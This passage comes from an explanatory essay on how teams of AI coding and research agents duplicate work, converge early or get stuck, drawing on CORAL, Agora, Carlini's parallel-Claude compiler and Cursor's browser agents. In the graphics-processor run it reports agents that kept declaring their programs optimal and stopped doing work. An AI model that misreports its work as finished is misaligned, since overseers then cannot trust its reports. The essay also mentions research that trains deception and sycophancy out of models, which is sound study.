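Both agents noticed the overlap afterwards, and both chose reserved prefixes as the next step. This time B posted a note claiming the work. But A had last checked the notes before B posted the claim, so A wrote the feature too. Within 13 minutes the agents had built two features twice, and the second versions did not improve the team's best score.

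The log reliably contained finished work, but an agent could learn of a peer's plans only if the peer wrote them down and the agent read the right note in time. CORAL also marked both of B's attempts as improvements because it compared each with its own parent. Counting the marked improvements from attempt 101 onwards gives four, although the team's best score rose only twice.

In Lazer and Friedman's model, two agents with the same string of 20 choices try the same change one time in 20, so they would do so twice in a row one time in 400. A and B tried the same change at both opportunities. Zhang, Ji and colleagues picked this trace because it shows the problem, so we can't use it to estimate how often such overlaps occur.

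### The same choice without any sharing

Zhang, Ji and colleagues' own system is close to an isolated baseline because its workers can't see each other's code or results. An advisor agent reads a summary of everyone's experiments and gives each worker a specific task. In one test, the researchers withheld these assignments. Three workers with the same starting code all added the same feature, which decodes special characters in text, and none improved the score. In both repeat runs, all three workers again made the same choice.

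Later in the first run, two workers wrote the same check for duplicate attributes, much like the one A and B had both written. Their files differed only in the name of one label. Neither could see the other's code, so copying can't explain the match. A common base model and starting point were apparently enough to produce it. Telling each worker what the others were about to do might have prevented the duplication.

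A central advisor can coordinate workers by giving them explicit assignments. In a run with the full system, one worker improved the handling of names and reached a score of 18.99. The advisor then asked a second worker to build on that change and sent the others to different parts of the program. The second worker reached 19.64.

To measure the effect of assignments, Zhang, Ji and colleagues restarted the system from saved states, with three runs for each version and 100 million more tokens per run. Withholding the assignments reduced the average gain by 10 to 84 percent, depending on the task and the saved state. This is much stronger evidence that assignments help than the trace alone provides.

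Zhang, Ji and colleagues also tried letting workers read the full record and each other's current programs, while still giving them assignments. On a task of speeding up code for a simulated chip, this cut the gain by 17 percent and 43 percent in runs started from two saved states. In a single full-length run, the final program took 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for the normal system. They attribute the loss to less focused reading material. They did not measure whether the workers' programs became more alike, so the results do not show whether the workers got stuck by copying each other.

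### A feature lost when the lead changed

Another CORAL run, on a compiler for the language Lua, shows a drawback of building on the leader. One agent added some number formats, raised the best score from 82.97 to 83.52, and wrote a note about it. About an hour later, a program from a different line of work took the lead with 86.81. It didn't include the new formats, so for the next 33 attempts the team's best program lacked a feature the team had already written.

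An agent checking old notes then found the feature and rebuilt it on the current leader, which raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two other agents soon restored the same feature without improving on that score. One had begun its session before the first repair appeared in the log. The shared notes preserved a discovery that copying the best peer would have discarded, but the delay in reading them led to duplicate work.

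A team can also get stuck on one solution when copying plays little part. In a CORAL run on code for graphics processors, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion. They kept declaring their programs optimal, and in 98 percent of the final 1,500 sessions they ran no tools. CORAL resumed each agent's old conversation after every restart, so the agent continued from where it had decided to stop. Tan and colleagues' agents got stuck on their own histories in much the same way.

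### Thirteen workers on one code history

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a record in which copying is easier to trace. Over nearly 12 days, 13 workers tried to set the weights of a small language model using 141 other trained models, without training the new model on any text. The score measures error in predicting text, so lower is better. Random weights scored 3.39, and a conventionally trained model of about the same size scores about 1.0.

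Nobody assigned tasks. The workers published their results, ideas and checks in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, and linked each entry to the ones it built on. They produced 1,703 entries, 1,124 of them with scores. The first 18 scored entries accounted for about 98 percent of the total improvement, lowering the score to 1.930, and the remaining 1,106 lowered it only to 1.899.

Most later work built on a single line of descent, while side branches were short and soon abandoned. Workers set a new best score 232 times, and 194 of those times at least one other account built on the new best entry within six hours. No single worker assembled the final method. The final program's ancestry included work from 15 accounts, and 115 of its 144 links connected entries by different accounts.

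The fast start and long plateau resemble those of the fully connected group in Lazer and Friedman's model, and some workers called their method a local optimum. But nobody knows how low the score could go without training, so the team may have been close to the limit of the task. A record of one team can't show whether it converged too early or was near that limit, and Zhang, Zou and colleagues say that measuring the effect on discovery requires a matched comparison.

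The record also leaves some doubt about who copied whom. Different accounts posted identical scores in 523 pairs of posts, and in 76 percent of these pairs the two posts came within an hour of each other. The matching scores could come from copying, reruns of the same program or even different methods. Information also spread outside the log. Eight workers ran on one machine and could see which programs the others were running, and several reported choosing experiments on that basis. To get a baseline of isolated workers, a researcher would have to close that channel as well as the log.

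### Recommending neglected branches

On May 2, about six days into the run, Zhang, Zou and colleagues tried to spread the workers out. They added a system that grouped entries with similar descriptions and recommended promising ones that few workers had followed. It ranked each candidate by the score

U = 100Q + C√(log(N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 100D/√(1 + ρ)

Q is the candidate's rank by result, from 0 to 1. N is the number of follow-on entries in the project, n is the number of those that descend from this candidate and were made by other accounts, and ρ is the number of other entries with nearly the same description. C and D set how much weight neglected and unusual entries get.

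Suppose N is 1,000, and C and D have their default values of 15 and 0.5. A leader with Q = 1, 99 descendants and 24 near-duplicates scores 100 + 4 + 10 = 114. A unique entry with Q = 0.6 and no descendants scores 60 + 39 + 50 = 149, so it ranks higher despite its worse result. Agora showed such entries separately from the leaders, and each worker could decide whether to refine or explore.

That evening, the researchers also changed the prompt for the eight workers on the shared machine, telling them to prefer neglected ideas if the largest group of similar entries held more than 30 percent of activity. The next day, 86 percent of these workers' descriptions mentioned the new information, up from under 1 percent. Within hours, the workers found useful edits to a type of layer that the leading method had left switched off. One of these edits set a new best score of 1.9028 early on May 3.

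The workers did start exploring a neglected area, but the benefit was small. The best score had already reached about 1.904 by May 1 and rose only about 0.005 after that, out of a total improvement of 1.49. Some of that gain might have come without any change. The recommendations and the new prompt also arrived together, and Zhang, Zou and colleagues say the two effects can't be separated using the record.

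The diagnosis itself depended on the threshold for counting descriptions as similar. At the researchers' threshold of 0.80, more than a third of all activity fell into one group, but at the default of 0.90, the largest group would have held about 8 percent.

### Sixteen agents behind one bug

A shared obstacle can make a team look as if it has run out of ideas. In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, as Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. This lock prevents the kind of overlap that occurred between A and B, because an agent can't miss a claim by failing to read a note.

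This worked well while many separate tests were failing. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), which was one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents didn't help. They did the same work because they all had the same problem to solve, not because they had abandoned better ideas to copy a leader.

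Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. Suppose ten of the files expose bugs. Compiling the whole kernel with the agents' compiler always fails, but a random tenth of the files contains one of those ten on average, so different agents can find and fix different bugs. The agents later needed another method to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which is the kind of interdependence that K represents.

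The way agents coordinate can slow them down and keep them from hard tasks. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes agents that built a web browser at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. At first the agents chose their own work and recorded it in a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents produced only as much as one to three would. They also avoided conflicts by making small, safe changes, and no agent took on the large, difficult tasks. A log of those changes would look like a narrow search, but copying did not cause it.

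A similar pile-up happened when the system required every version of the code to be fully correct. One small error could stop all progress, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin eventually let some errors stand for a while and had planner agents hand out tasks to workers that didn't communicate. The planners resemble the advisor in Zhang, Ji and colleagues' system. The account also fits the theory of divided control, in which agents can block each other without copying anything. But Lin changed many other things too, including the models, so we can't tell from the account how much the planners contributed.

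### Agents that read the same papers

Agents can also repeat work from outside their own team. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a scope as broad as a whole field and let them choose their own problems from a collection of papers. The agents later searched the literature and found that some of their results were already known. They may have rediscovered these results independently or reproduced them from training data. Access to more of the literature could prevent some of this repetition, just as access to a peer's plans could have helped A and B.

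When all the agents read the same material, it is hardest to tell whether they copied each other or chose the same method independently. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. Before each run, other agents compiled a survey of published methods. All five copies read this survey and shared a forum and a leaderboard, partly to avoid duplicating work. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that 98 percent of the methods proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) relied on one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

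The agents may have copied this technique from the leaderboard, picked it from the survey or favoured it from the start because they ran on one model. They also made the least progress on sycophancy, closing 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 39 to 96 percent on the other nine faults. Premature convergence could explain this, but sycophancy may be harder to fix, and the technique may be the best available. Running the same five agents without the leaderboard and forum, and then also without the survey, would help separate these explanations.
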